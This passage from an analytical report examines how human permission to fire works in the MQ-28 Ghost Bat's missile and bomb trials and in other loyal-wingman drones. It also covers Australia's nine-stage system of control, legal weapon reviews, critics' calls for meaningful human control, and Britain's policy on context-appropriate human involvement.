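People in one aircraft therefore identified the target, and people in another authorised the attack. The E-7A's crew could have checked the fighter's track against their own radar, but Boeing didn't say whether they did. Everyone on a test range also knows beforehand which aircraft is the target, so the trial is poor evidence of how well this division of work would catch a mistaken identification.

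On the day Australia announced the shot, TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* noted that photographs showed no infrared search sensor on the drone and asked where its targeting data came from. According to Boeing, the data came from the F/A-18F. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* pointed out that neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the drone could have identified and tracked the target alone. If it had done so, the operator would have been approving an attack based on the drone's own identification.

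It is also not entirely clear who gave permission. Boeing wrote that authorisation came "from the E-7A", which can carry about ten mission crew. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the Australian air force, was more specific. According to the Australian Department of Defence's transcript of the press conference, he said that the custodian "provided the command authorities" for the drone to deploy, engage and fire. That makes the custodian and the authoriser the same person, or at least members of the same crew. His wording still leaves open whether the custodian made the decision or passed on one from a more senior officer.

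According to FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*, people gave the drone only four commands. This is good evidence that the controller wasn't steering it, but weaker evidence about how much control people had over the weapon, because a single command to fire, given after a careful look at the target, involves more human judgement than twenty commands to turn.

The absence of a pilot may matter more than the number of commands. In a crewed engagement, a controller in a radar aircraft may clear a fighter to attack, but the pilot still decides whether to fire and might notice something the controller has missed, such as a second aircraft close to the target. The MQ-28 had nobody aboard to make that second decision, so the E-7A's permission seems to have been the last human act before launch.

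### The bomb drop at Point Mugu

In the second trial, which Boeing announced on 1 December 2026, the drone dropped an inert GBU-39/B, a small guided bomb. As in the missile shot, the drone moved into position before it received permission, this time from a Boeing operator on the ground. According to Boeing's account in Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026), the drone attacked a "designated ground target".

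The date of the MQ-28's first GBU-39 release is uncertain. D'Urso (2026), in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Releases GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb for the First Time*, noted that the drone had already completed three flights over the range by May, and that Boeing's announcement again mentioned three. The file name of Boeing's photograph of the drop includes the digits 110426, which would mean 11 April 2026 in the Australian date format and 4 November 2026 in the American one. The Australian reading fits the May report better.

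Boeing's word "authorised" does not show how much the operator had to decide, because Boeing did not say who designated the target or when. If planners chose the target and loaded its coordinates before take-off, the operator may only have had to confirm that the drone was in position and the range was clear. If the coordinates arrived during the flight, the operator may also have had to judge the target.

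The operator was also a company employee, so the trial shows that the drone can wait for permission from the ground, but not whom an air force would trust to give it. Using a civilian is normal when dropping an inert bomb on a test range. In a war, a civilian who approved a real attack would probably be taking a direct part in hostilities, and could lose legal protection from attack while doing so. Air forces therefore have good reason to give the job to military personnel.

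In its announcements of both trials, Boeing did not say what the operator saw, how long the decision took or whether the operator could withdraw permission. The operator might have had live video of the target or only a symbol on a map. According to Boeing, the drone reached its firing position before it received permission, so the operator may have had only a second or two to withdraw that permission. An operator who gave permission while the drone was still several minutes from its firing position would have more time.

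The operator approved the release in both trials. A trial in which the operator refused the release, or approved it and then withdrew approval, would be a better test of human control.

### How permission reaches the weapon

Many Western aircraft and weapons share an electrical standard, MIL-STD-1760, which includes a signal called release consent. A weapon that follows the standard should ignore safety-critical commands, such as an order to fire, unless this signal is on. In a crewed fighter, the pilot's trigger or release button can turn it on. In a drone, either a message from its controller or a decision by its own software has to turn it on.

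The controller's message could turn on the signal for one weapon and one target for a few seconds. Or it could put the drone into a mode where its software turns the signal on whenever it determines that the conditions are right. A person has authorised the shot in both designs, but in the second the software controls when the permission is used, and perhaps how often. Boeing has not said which design is closer to the MQ-28's.

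The message also has to identify the target correctly. Combat systems usually give each track a number, so an operator might approve an attack on track 12. If two aircraft fly close together and then separate, the software can attach the number to the wrong one. The drone then attacks an aircraft the operator didn't approve, even though the message arrived intact. A careful designer would have the software cancel the permission whenever the track numbers might have been swapped.

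Testers can check part of the authorisation process without firing a weapon. The US Air Force flew its YFQ-44A wingman with inert weapons, then tested the data link between drone and weapon in simulation, before the aircraft fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. It wanted to confirm that the drone carried out its operator's commands precisely. Such tests can't show whether the operator had enough information to give the right command.

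### What "authorised" can mean

Permission to fire can cover anything from one aircraft to everything in a large area.

| What the person permits | Example | What the software still decides |
|---|---|---|
| One target | "Fire one missile at track 12" | The exact position and moment of launch |
| A class of targets | "Fire at any bomber of this type" | Which aircraft belong to the class, and which to attack |
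| An area and time | "Fire at hostile aircraft in this zone for 20 minutes" | Which aircraft are hostile, which to attack and when |
| A choice the machine made, unless the person vetoes it | The drone announces that it will attack track 12 in four seconds, and nobody objects | The target and the attack, unless a veto arrives in time |

In the fourth case, the drone fires unless the controller vetoes the attack. A controller who reads the warning and deliberately lets the attack go ahead has made a decision, but the drone also fires if the controller is looking at another screen and has decided nothing. Calling the shot authorised in that situation would be misleading, unless "authorised" refers to an earlier decision to switch on the veto system.

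Commanders gave broad permissions to fire before loyal wingmen existed. NATO air defence crews work under orders such as "weapons tight", which lets them fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons free", which lets them fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. A commander who gives either order approves attacks on aircraft that may not have taken off yet. The crew still choose each target, but no person does if the same order goes to a drone whose software identifies and chooses targets.

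Suppose 60 aircraft cross an area in an hour, 6 of them hostile, and a drone's software mistakenly labels 2% of the other 54 as hostile. That is about one aircraft:

54 × 0.02 = 1.08

With permission for the whole area, a group of drones with enough missiles would attack it. Requiring a controller to approve each target reduces wrongful attacks only to the extent that the controller catches errors. If the controller has time to look and catches four in five errors, the expected number of wrongful attacks falls to about 0.2. If the controller is rushed and catches one in five, it falls only to 0.9.

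The weapon load also limits how much harm one broad permission can do. Newdick and Rogoway reported that the larger Block 3 MQ-28 could carry two AIM-120s or four small bombs internally, with provision for three external weapon stations. A permission with no limit on the number of shots could therefore let one aircraft drop four bombs without using the external stations. Adding "one weapon only" to the order would be a simple safeguard.

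The two MQ-28 trials cannot show which kind of permission the drone is built for. At Woomera, one drone carried one missile and had one target. Permission to attack that target, any target of its kind or anything in the area would have produced the same shot. Boeing's wording suggests permission for a single target, and the order of events it describes rules out a simple veto, because the drone waited for approval before firing. A trial with two targets, only one of them approved, would be more informative.

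American officials have also used wording that could cover more than a single shot. General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes, said of the YFQ-44A firing that such drones can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Those parameters could limit the drone to one tracked target for ten seconds, or let it attack any aircraft of the listed types within a zone 50 kilometres wide.

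### After the weapon leaves

An AIM-120 doesn't need the drone to guide it all the way to its target. Before launch, the missile receives the target's position and speed, which it uses to calculate where to intercept it. In flight, it can receive updates over a data link. Near the target, it switches on its own radar and homes in by itself.

Suppose the target is 40 kilometres away and flying towards the drone at 250 metres per second, the missile averages 1,000 metres per second, and it switches on its radar 15 kilometres from the target. The distance between missile and target shrinks by 1,250 metres every second:

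(40,000 − 15,000) / 1,250 = 20 seconds to switch on the radar

15,000 / 1,250 = 12 seconds from there to impact

The last human decision in this example comes 32 seconds before impact. If the target turned back immediately after launch and the missile received no updates, the target could be almost 10 kilometres from its predicted position 20 seconds after launch. The missile's radar might then find nothing, or it might find another aircraft. Boeing has not said which aircraft, if any, sent updates to the missile at Woomera.

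People have even less chance to change their minds after releasing a GBU-39/B. The bomb glides to a set of coordinates using satellite navigation and inertial sensors, and this basic version has no data link to receive new orders. Its range is more than 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres). At an average of 200 metres per second, a glide of that length takes a little over six minutes, during which someone could walk about 500 metres, perhaps to the target. Boeing did not disclose how far the bomb flew at Point Mugu.

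Neither problem is specific to drones, because a pilot who fires the same missile or drops the same bomb from a crewed fighter gives up control at the same moment. Few people would call an AIM-120 an autonomous weapon, since a person has normally picked a particular target before launch. That reasoning doesn't apply if an operator has approved only an area and the drone's software chooses the target. The drone and the missile are then both acting independently, and no person has chosen the aircraft the missile hits.

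### An autonomous attack with a human's permission

Boeing called the Woomera shot an "autonomous weapon engagement" and said in the same announcement that the drone had received authorisation from the E-7A. Speaking about the bomb drop, Amy List, who runs Boeing's Australian defence business, described a "flexible autonomous combat system", and her colleague Colin Miller said such aircraft kept humans in control.

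These descriptions are compatible if "autonomous" refers to how the drone flew, positioned itself and carried out the attack, and "authorised" refers to the decision to attack. The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and the descriptions conflict if "autonomous weapon engagement" means an attack by such a weapon. As far as the public accounts show, neither trial was an attack of that kind. Air & Space Forces Magazine used the more careful word "semi-autonomous".

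Boeing has a commercial reason to use both descriptions. Air forces want to know that the drone can do a lot by itself, while the public wants to know that it can't kill anyone without human involvement. Politicians have similar reasons. At a press conference three months before the missile shot (Australian Department of Defence, *Press Conference, Woomera*, 2025), the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, contrasted the MQ-28 with drones that an operator pilots constantly. He called it "an autonomous aerial vehicle" and said it was meant to "detect, track and destroy" enemy combatants. He was describing the aircraft's purpose rather than its release rules, but someone who heard only that sentence could easily conclude that it would fire by itself.

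The drone's planned autonomy extends to targeting. Janes reported that the trials earlier in 2025 assessed how its autonomous behaviours could help with the first four steps of air combat: find, fix, track and target. The usual American list has two more, engage and assess. Since the "target" step normally includes choosing what to attack and with which weapon, the software could help select a target, one of the two critical functions, while a person keeps control of firing. Boeing said the autonomy would "complement" these steps, which could mean anything from sorting radar tracks to recommending a target.

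Official publicity can also leave out the human decision. The Australian Department of Defence's (2025) news article about the missile shot described how technicians had developed new procedures to load the missile onto an aircraft so low to the ground, but did not say who had authorised the drone to fire it. By contrast, a trade press report, Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*, emphasised that the E-7A crew had cleared the engagement and supervised the drone through the shot.

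### Who would authorise fire from other wingmen

The US Air Force's rule for its own wingmen is that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". Statements about the Australian, European, Chinese and Russian drones are mostly less direct, and some come from people with no power over how an air force would use the aircraft.

| Aircraft | Source of the statement | Who would authorise fire |
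|---|---|---|
| MQ-28 | Official and company, about actual trials | An operator in a radar aircraft or on the ground |
| StormFighter | Official, about a plan | Typhoon pilots would control the drones, but that may not include release |
| Valkyrie | Company | A human operator, probably a fighter pilot |
| CA-1 Europa | Company | Unclear |
| GJ-11 | Commentator on state television | The second crew member of a J-20S |
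| FH-97A | State-owned company | Unclear |
| S-70 | Official, about flight tests | Unclear |

Official statements deserve the most weight because governments can turn them into orders. A company can describe how its product works, but its customers may change the settings. State media are the weakest source, though a commentator on Chinese state television is unlikely to contradict the military openly.

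Australia's evidence is the strongest because Chappell was describing something his air force had done, but it may not settle who will authorise attacks in service. Boeing is adding links that would let the drone's custodian work from a crewed aircraft, a ground station or a ship at "unlimited" distance, and its software lets each customer tailor command and control. If the link ran through a geostationary satellite, a picture would take about half a second to reach the operator and an order to return, plus processing time. A jet flying at 250 metres per second moves only about 125 metres in half a second, so delay is a smaller problem than jamming.

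Wes Streeting has officially described British Typhoon pilots controlling five drones each, but this does not establish who would authorise an attack. A pilot could direct the drones while a commander in a radar aircraft approved shots. Similarly, the F/A-18F at Woomera worked with the drone but did not authorise it to fire.

Airbus, which makes one of Germany's two candidates, promises that people will make the critical decisions but does not specify whether one decision can cover several targets. Helsing, which makes the other, advertises the CA-1 Europa's autonomy but does not say who would authorise a weapon release. People kept the decision to attack with Helsing's HX-2 and in its Gripen flights, so it is reasonable to expect a similar rule for the CA-1, but its advertising does not promise one. In France, Dassault said in 2024 that its planned combat drone for the Rafale fighter would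 have autonomous control with a human in the loop.

In the clearest Chinese statement, Wei Dongxu said that the person in the J-20S's back seat would order the drones to attack. Such an order could cover one aircraft or a whole formation. The manufacturer reportedly claimed that the J-20S could guide drone strikes, which is vaguer because guiding a strike does not necessarily include approving it. The FH-97A's designers called it an "intelligent assistant" for the pilot. That suggests the pilot is in charge, but the description would also fit a drone that picks the target and prompts the pilot for quick approval.

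The Russian defence ministry's 2019 statements about the S-70 covered its flying and sensors but not who would release its weapons. The glide bomb in the wreckage of the S-70 lost over Ukraine suggests that Russia had armed the drone, but it is still unclear whether the Su-57's pilot, someone on the ground or the S-70's own software would have decided when to drop the bomb.

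## Australia's system of control applied to the MQ-28 Ghost Bat

In Australian policy, an operator's permission to fire is one of many points at which people control a weapon. Australia set out this view in March 2019 in "Australia's System of Control and applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems", a paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The paper describes controls that build on one another, from a weapon's first design to its use. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) records Australia's argument that this approach keeps people accountable and responsible.

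Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, illustrates the system of control with a soldier's rifle. A government decides to buy it, testers measure how well it performs, lawyers check that it meets legal standards, instructors train the soldier, and commanders set limits on when to shoot. All of them help control the shot before the soldier pulls the trigger.

However, the soldier still decides to pull it. The Australian paper's central claim is that control is the sum of all these measures and need not include a person approving each shot. Sanders, a former legal officer in the Australian Army, takes this to mean that a weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, if its design and the limits on its deployment were good enough. In both of the MQ-28's publicised weapon trials, an operator approved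 the release, which the system of control allows but doesn't require.

### The nine stages

*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) lists the nine stages of Australia's system of control. The table adds an imaginary example of each stage, in which a drone guards a radar aircraft.

| Stage | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Ministers and lawyers set the limits | The government wants an armed escort for use against aircraft only |
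| 2. Design and development | Engineers build in functions and safeguards | The software cannot release a missile outside a boundary |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Testers measure performance, and lawyers review the weapon | Testers count how often the drone mistakes an airliner for a bomber |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The air force accepts the weapon and qualifies its operators | Operators must show that they can spot a false label |
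| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Commanders choose weapons for an operation | They take missiles and leave the bombs behind |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Commanders limit where, when and against what the weapon works | The drone may fire only over open sea |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Crews prepare for that operation | They rehearse with the local airline routes |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Governments and commanders issue rules of engagement and targeting orders | One approval covers one aircraft |
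| 9. After-action evaluation | Reviewers examine what happened | They compare the drone's recording with the operator's account |

Each stage depends on information from the others. If testers find that the software confuses bombers with airliners in heavy rain, commanders can ground the drone in bad weather, but only if they are told about the finding. Sanders notes that Australia still has to specify how a limit set at one stage binds people at later stages, who may be working years afterwards.

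### Law and design

Australia's main rules on military AI are in the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). They require lawful use, adherence to five ethical principles and controls in proportion to the risk. At each point in a system's life, one identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, is accountable for what it does. If an MQ-28 attacked the wrong aircraft, this officer would be accountable even if the software was at fault. The officer can delegate work but not accountability, and must document the system's risks and limitations before handing over to a successor.

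The Accountable Officer also chooses the control model, which is how people and the system interact. The policy's examples include a human in the loop, a human on the loop and machines teaming with other machines. It sets no minimum control model for weapons, so an officer could put a human on the loop for the MQ-28 if that was lawful and suited the risk.

An older document, "A Method for Ethical AI in Defence", gives developers more practical help. Government scientists published it in 2021, drawing on a 2019 workshop with 104 people from 45 organisations. Devitt and Copeland describe its five topics as responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability (records of what the AI did). It offers project teams a checklist and a risk table, and contractors on larger, riskier programmes would also write a plan for legal and ethical problems. A wingman's risk table might include "operator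 approves the wrong track", with a remedy, a deadline and the name of the person responsible.

The method does not represent the government's views, and the 2026 policy does not list it as a related document. Devitt led the work on it, so Devitt and Copeland's favourable account is not independent. Their examples of its use do not include the MQ-28.

In 2019, the air force committed to keep evaluating which decisions machines could make and which had to be left to people. In February 2021, the month of the drone's first flight, Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts said that ethical and legal issues had to be resolved at the same pace as the technology. The drone has since progressed from following a preprogrammed route to releasing live weapons, but the air force does not appear to have published a list of the decisions the drone may make.

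### Testing and legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers first check whether the weapon is banned outright, then consider whether forces using it as expected could distinguish military targets from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain and take precautions. The duty covers study and development as well as purchase, so Australian lawyers should have started reviewing the MQ-28 long before it enters service.

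Reviewers have more to check when a weapon is autonomous. Testers can fire a rifle many times at a known distance and count the hits. Sanders points out that with a drone that chose its own targets, they would have to measure whether the software recognised the right objects and whether it would abort if something else came within the area the weapon could damage. Somebody would then have to set an acceptable error rate. A test can show that software mislabels one aircraft in a thousand, but Sanders considers it partly a policy decision whether that rate is low enough to be lawful.

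The review also depends on the operator's role. If an operator examines each target before approving an attack, reviewers can count on that person to notice an airliner, but software that chooses the target must be able to detect one itself. A review based on the missile shot at Woomera, where a fighter crew identified the target, would therefore not be enough for a drone that identifies targets on its own.

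According to Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, the defence department told a committee that it conducts legal reviews of new and materially modified weapons before acquiring and using them, and that it will not deploy a weapon it cannot use lawfully. Outsiders can't check this for the MQ-28, because states need not disclose their reviews and no review of this aircraft appears to be public. It is also unclear whether one has been finished. The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, told the same committee that no mechanism exists to make a state carry out a review.

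Australia has at least acknowledged, in its statement to the UN expert group, *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (Australian Mission in Geneva, 2017), that these legal reviews would become more complex as weapons became more automated. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists an Australian paper from August 2024 about expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons.

The public test evidence would be thin support for such a review. Two successful releases in two trials are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of only about 22%, because the chance of two successes in a row would then be:

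0.22 × 0.22 = 0.05, or 5%

Companies also have little reason to publicise failures. More importantly, the trials tested whether the drone could attack an approved target, while lawyers would want to know what it does when the target is wrong. Simulations and unpublicised flights may have tested this, but the results are not public.

### Training and the choice of mission

Public accounts of Wing Commander Phil Parsons's training on the MQ-28 don't cover what operators must prove before they can authorise a weapon. The 2026 policy requires training that matches the risk. The hardest skill for this job may be recognising when the software is wrong. The research organisation RAND Australia warned the parliamentary committee about automation bias, the tendency of even experienced people to trust a machine over their own judgement. An examiner could test for it by showing a trainee 100 tracks,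 five of them with false labels, and counting how many of the false labels the trainee caught.

Stages five to seven are largely blank for the MQ-28 because Australia has not yet sent it to war. They could contain strict limits. Software may be unable to judge whether civilian harm is proportionate, since that depends on the time, the place and the target's military value at that moment. Sanders suggests that people could add a control, during programming or deployment, that prevents an autonomous weapon from making strikes that require this judgement. For example, commanders might let a drone fire at hostile aircraft in a closed zone over open sea but require human approval for each bomb. Australia does not appear to have published any such limit for the MQ-28.

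### Orders and records

Rules of engagement and targeting orders come next, and those for the MQ-28 are secret if they exist yet. Sanders expects such orders to need more detail for autonomous weapons than for ordinary ones. A commander can tell a fighter pilot to attack hostile aircraft in a zone and rely on the pilot to interpret "hostile". If a drone chooses its own targets, someone has to specify what evidence is enough to call an aircraft hostile, how many shots the drone may take and when its permission ends. The 2026 policy lists parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General among the bodies that oversee the defence department. They examine policy, spending and past conduct, and would not normally see an order before a mission.

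Review after use requires good records. Glen Schafer, former head of a government-backed research centre on autonomous systems, argues that nobody can put a machine on trial, but that investigators could reconstruct its decisions from a complete record (Powell, in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*). For the MQ-28, the record would need to include what the sensors detected, which contacts the software rejected, what the operator saw and when the approval arrived. If a missile hit the wrong aircraft, investigators could then tell whether the operator was careless or had only two seconds to decide and was shown a false label for the target.

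Air forces accept that they will lose some of these drones, and a record stored only on board would be lost with the aircraft. The drone could send a copy back during the flight, but jamming may block the link. Reviewers might therefore have the least evidence about missions in which a drone was lost. The public accounts of the two weapon trials don't describe what the MQ-28 records.

### From test aircraft to Block 3

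The air force is on track to have ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028, according to *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026). That matches the contract for nine Block 2 aircraft and the first Block 3. Block 3 has larger wings and internal weapon bays (D'Urso). In both weapon trials, the drone carried its weapon on the same pylon under the fuselage (Newdick and Rogoway), so neither trial tested a release from a bay. A bay adds doors that must open at the right moment, and the airflow around it can push a weapon back towards the aircraft.

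The defence department has said it reviews materially modified weapons. A new wing and weapon bay are easy to recognise as modifications, but software changes are harder to recognise. Within minutes, an engineer could change the confidence score needed to display a target. This would affect which targets the controller sees without altering the airframe.

Some lawyers have asked whether AI that supports targeting decisions needs a new legal review whenever developers update, retrain or replace its model. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, proposes that the defence department publish what would trigger such a review. The 2026 policy requires personnel to seek early legal advice on whether and when a review is necessary, but doesn't specify which software changes would require one.

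A full review after every change would be slow, and developers of combat software make changes constantly. A reasonable compromise would be to require a full review for any change to how the drone recognises targets, ranks them or releases weapons. Engineers could update the landing software without one. This would still require care, because a change to the route planner can affect which targets come within range.

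### What the critics want

The system of control is a list of steps people must take, and its critics object that it doesn't specify an outcome to avoid. Engineers, lawyers and commanders could complete and document every stage and still produce a drone that fires without human approval.

In *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024), the Australian Human Rights Commission argues that Australia relies too much on Article 36 reviews, and recommends a national definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The Commission doubts that AI can ever weigh civilian deaths against military gain, because AI does not understand the value of human life. It also doubts that current software can reliably tell when someone is surrendering. These objections are much stronger for bombs than for air-to-air missiles, because an enemy bomber over open sea is unlikely to have civilians near it, whereas a target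 vehicle in a town probably does. The MQ-28 has now released a bomb as well as a missile.

In its evidence to parliament, the commission asked for an *informed* human in the loop who actively checks what the software recommends, and for a ban on lethal weapons that cannot work this way. Human Rights Watch (2024) wants international law to require meaningful human control, and argues that giving life-and-death decisions to machines "crosses a dangerous line".

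The disarmament group SafeGround welcomes domestic rules but thinks they are not enough without new international law (*Australia Drags its Feet on Autonomous Weapons Regulation*). In its more recent primer, *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025), SafeGround discusses the Ghost Bat and criticises Australian policy for lacking limits on autonomy. This criticism still applies to the 2026 policy, which leaves the choice of control model to an official.

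Defenders of the system can reply that earlier layers catch errors that a hurried final approval would miss. In the earlier example of 54 harmless aircraft, a rushed controller reduced the expected number of wrongful attacks only from 1.08 to about 0.9. Suppose instead that testers found the fault and engineers cut the software's error rate from 2% to 0.2%:

54 × 0.002 = 0.11 wrongful attacks

Better testing would then prevent far more wrongful attacks than the rushed controller, even if nobody approved the shots. But a careful controller who caught four errors in five would reduce the figure further, to about 0.02. The example therefore supports investing in the earlier layers but gives little reason to remove the controller's approval.

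The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, and they may not. If the library of aircraft types lacks a new airliner, the software may label it a bomber. Testers who use the same library won't find the fault, and the operator's screen will show the wrong label. An operator who can look at live video, or a radar crew with its own data, could catch an error that another check against the same library would miss.

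Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales, doubts the value of final approval for different reasons. Baker told Powell that a human in the loop needs a reliable link, and that with such a link you "might just as well" use a remotely piloted system. This seems overstated, because a controller who can't steer five drones at once may still be able to approve one shot from each, and an approval needs contact for seconds rather than hours. Baker's stronger point is that nobody knows whether a human in the loop improves the results, since operators may accept whatever the software suggests.

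The Australian Mission in Geneva also argued, in its 2018 statement *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, that an uncontrolled or unpredictable weapon has no military utility. That gives militaries a real incentive to avoid unreliable weapons, but not to avoid a drone that reliably fires at the right aircraft without human approval. Such a drone would be very useful, and it is the weapon that Human Rights Watch wants to prevent.

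A system with many layers can also make it hard to hold anyone responsible, as Sanders concedes. After a wrongful attack, the operator could say that the label was false, the commander that the software had passed its tests, and the tester that the drone had flown in untested conditions. The Accountable Officer partly solves this problem because somebody always answers for the system, but that person may have inherited the fault from a predecessor and never met the operator.

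### Parliament and the missing standard

Australian parliamentarians have disagreed about whether existing law is enough to regulate autonomous weapons. In 2015 a Senate committee was not convinced that it was, and recommended that the government support international efforts to regulate them. After hearing evidence in March 2024, a subcommittee examining the defence department's 2022–23 annual report judged that existing humanitarian law, and Article 36 in particular, could regulate AI in current and future weapons.

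The subcommittee gave little explanation beyond finding the evidence for this view persuasive. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, had testified that the existing rules could in principle deal with new technology, though many might need to be reinterpreted. He also warned that criminal law usually looks for a person who acted with intent and knowledge, and that there might be no such person behind an autonomous attack. The state would still be responsible. Under this reasoning, which the subcommittee accepted, Australia could be answerable for a wrongful attack by an MQ-28, but there might be nobody to prosecute.

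Its more useful, practical advice was that the department should develop ways to test AI weapons before they enter service, design them to reduce automation bias and train personnel in the weapons' limitations. Researchers in Liivoja's group had told it that the department's AI policy was "confused and convoluted". The 2026 policy is at least clearer about who is accountable.

The subcommittee was less careful about human control. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, had recommended keeping humans in or on the loop for lethal weapons. The subcommittee thought this was consistent with the Human Rights Commission's position. But the commission wanted an informed human in the loop, whereas a human on the loop can only veto. More recently, ASPI's *Aligning for advantage* (2025) recommended that the department update its guidance and concepts for autonomous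 systems.

Australia has not filled this gap at the UN either. Australia's *Working paper* (2025), dated 26 November, covers landmines, reporting and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in general. It supports the expert group's work on autonomous weapons but sets no standard of human control and doesn't mention the system of control. Because the paper is so general, the omission is weak evidence that Australia has abandoned the idea. The Cove reports that 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, and that Australia was not among them. Powell writes that Australia currently opposes a new binding treaty but is still taking part in the talks.

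The Cove's article describes what the missing standard could mean for a commander. In its scenario, an allied country's AI recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer's advice. Humanitarian law applies, but published Australian doctrine contains no settled procedure for applying it to the AI's recommendation. The scenario concerns targeting advice rather than wingmen, but an E-7A operator approving a shot from an MQ-28 could face much the same problem.

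The article suggests procedures that units could try before the doctrine is issued. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A second person would have to approve riskier strikes, and the legal officer would work through five set questions. These checks would be sensible before bombing a building, but there may be no time for them in air combat. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 22.5 kilometres in 90 seconds. People would have to settle most of the answers before take-off, which is how the system of control is supposed to work.

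In the article, the commander uses some of those 90 seconds to ask the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The legal officer takes two seconds to answer. Australian and American officials have discussed having American pilots command Australian MQ-28s. A pilot doing so from a single-seat cockpit might face the same question with no legal officer there to answer it.

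## Britain's rule of context-appropriate human involvement

In the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British government insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". This rule is much shorter than Australia's description of human control, which covers nine stages of work from making the law to reviewing what happened. The ministry deliberately left open which people must take part, when and how much, so that officials could settle the type of human control case by case.

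The ministry gave two examples of what the rule could mean. A person could supervise the weapon in real time, or people could control it through "operational parameters", which are limits they set beforehand, such as an area, a type of target or a length of time. Either could be enough, so a drone that attacks aircraft inside a zone that a commander drew an hour earlier could comply even if nobody is watching when it fires.

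To explain why live supervision might be a mistake, the ministry imagined a warship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. If the ship detects one 50 kilometres away, flying at 1,700 metres per second, the time to impact is:

50,000 / 1,700 = 29 seconds

The ship's interceptor needs part of that time to reach the incoming missile, and waiting for a sailor to approve the shot might use up the rest. A slower cruise missile, at 250 metres per second, would take 200 seconds to cover the same distance, which is long enough for a person to approve a shot at one missile, though perhaps not at twenty. The example is a good argument for automatic defence against the fastest weapons, but a weaker one for letting a wingman choose which aircraft or vehicles to attack, since those targets usually leave more time for a person to decide.

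In the policy, the ministry also cautioned that a more autonomous system is not necessarily a more capable one. It made human-machine teaming, in which people and software share the work, its default approach to AI. Its reasons were largely practical. It expected these teams to be more effective and easier to fix when something went wrong.

### What "no fully autonomous weapons" means

In an annex to the policy, the Ministry of Defence wrote that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". The meaning of this promise depends on the rule on human involvement, because the ministry did not define "fully autonomous" separately. It made the promise straight after rejecting weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, so it presumably meant those weapons.

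On that reading, the promise adds almost nothing to the rule. Every British weapon of this kind must have context-appropriate human involvement, so no weapon the ministry has approved can be fully autonomous, however much its software does. If a critic pointed to a drone that chose its own targets, the ministry would answer that a commander had set its limits.

Britain used to define autonomy differently. Its 2011 military doctrine, largely kept in 2017, reserved "autonomous" for a system that could understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. No such system existed, and according to the 2017 doctrine, none was likely soon. A drone that searched an area and bombed whatever matched its target library would have counted as automated rather than autonomous. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI complained that this definition put Britain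 out of step with most other governments.

The 2022 policy set a much lower threshold for autonomy. Its definition, which is close to NATO's, covers systems that decide and act towards a goal within defined parameters. British officials can now call a wingman autonomous, and they use "fully autonomous" for the kind of system that the old definition described.

Suppose a pilot orders a drone to shoot down hostile aircraft in a closed zone over the sea for the next 20 minutes. The link fails after five. The drone then detects an aircraft, identifies it as an enemy bomber and destroys it. Whether this was a fully autonomous weapon depends on the definition.

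| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous, or fully autonomous | The drone in the example |
|---|---|---|
| British doctrine, 2011 and 2017 | It understands higher-level intent and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight | Probably only automated |
| British policy, 2022 | It identifies, selects and attacks targets without context-appropriate human involvement | Not fully autonomous, if the limits of zone and time are enough |
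| House of Lords committee, 2023 | Once active, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator | Fully autonomous |

The last definition comes from *Proceed with Caution*, the December 2023 report of a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. The committee wanted the government to adopt its own operational definition and ensure human control throughout a weapon's life. In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt an official definition. It also argued that caution was already embedded throughout its approach, Computer Weekly reported.

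The government has a reasonable case against a detailed technical definition, because software changes quickly and a manufacturer could design a weapon to fall just outside the wording. The Ministry of Defence made much the same point in 2022, when it said that international rules should not become redundant or easy to circumvent as technology develops. But without a definition, neither Parliament nor anyone else can check whether Britain has kept its promise, because the ministry decides both what involvement is appropriate and whether a weapon has it.

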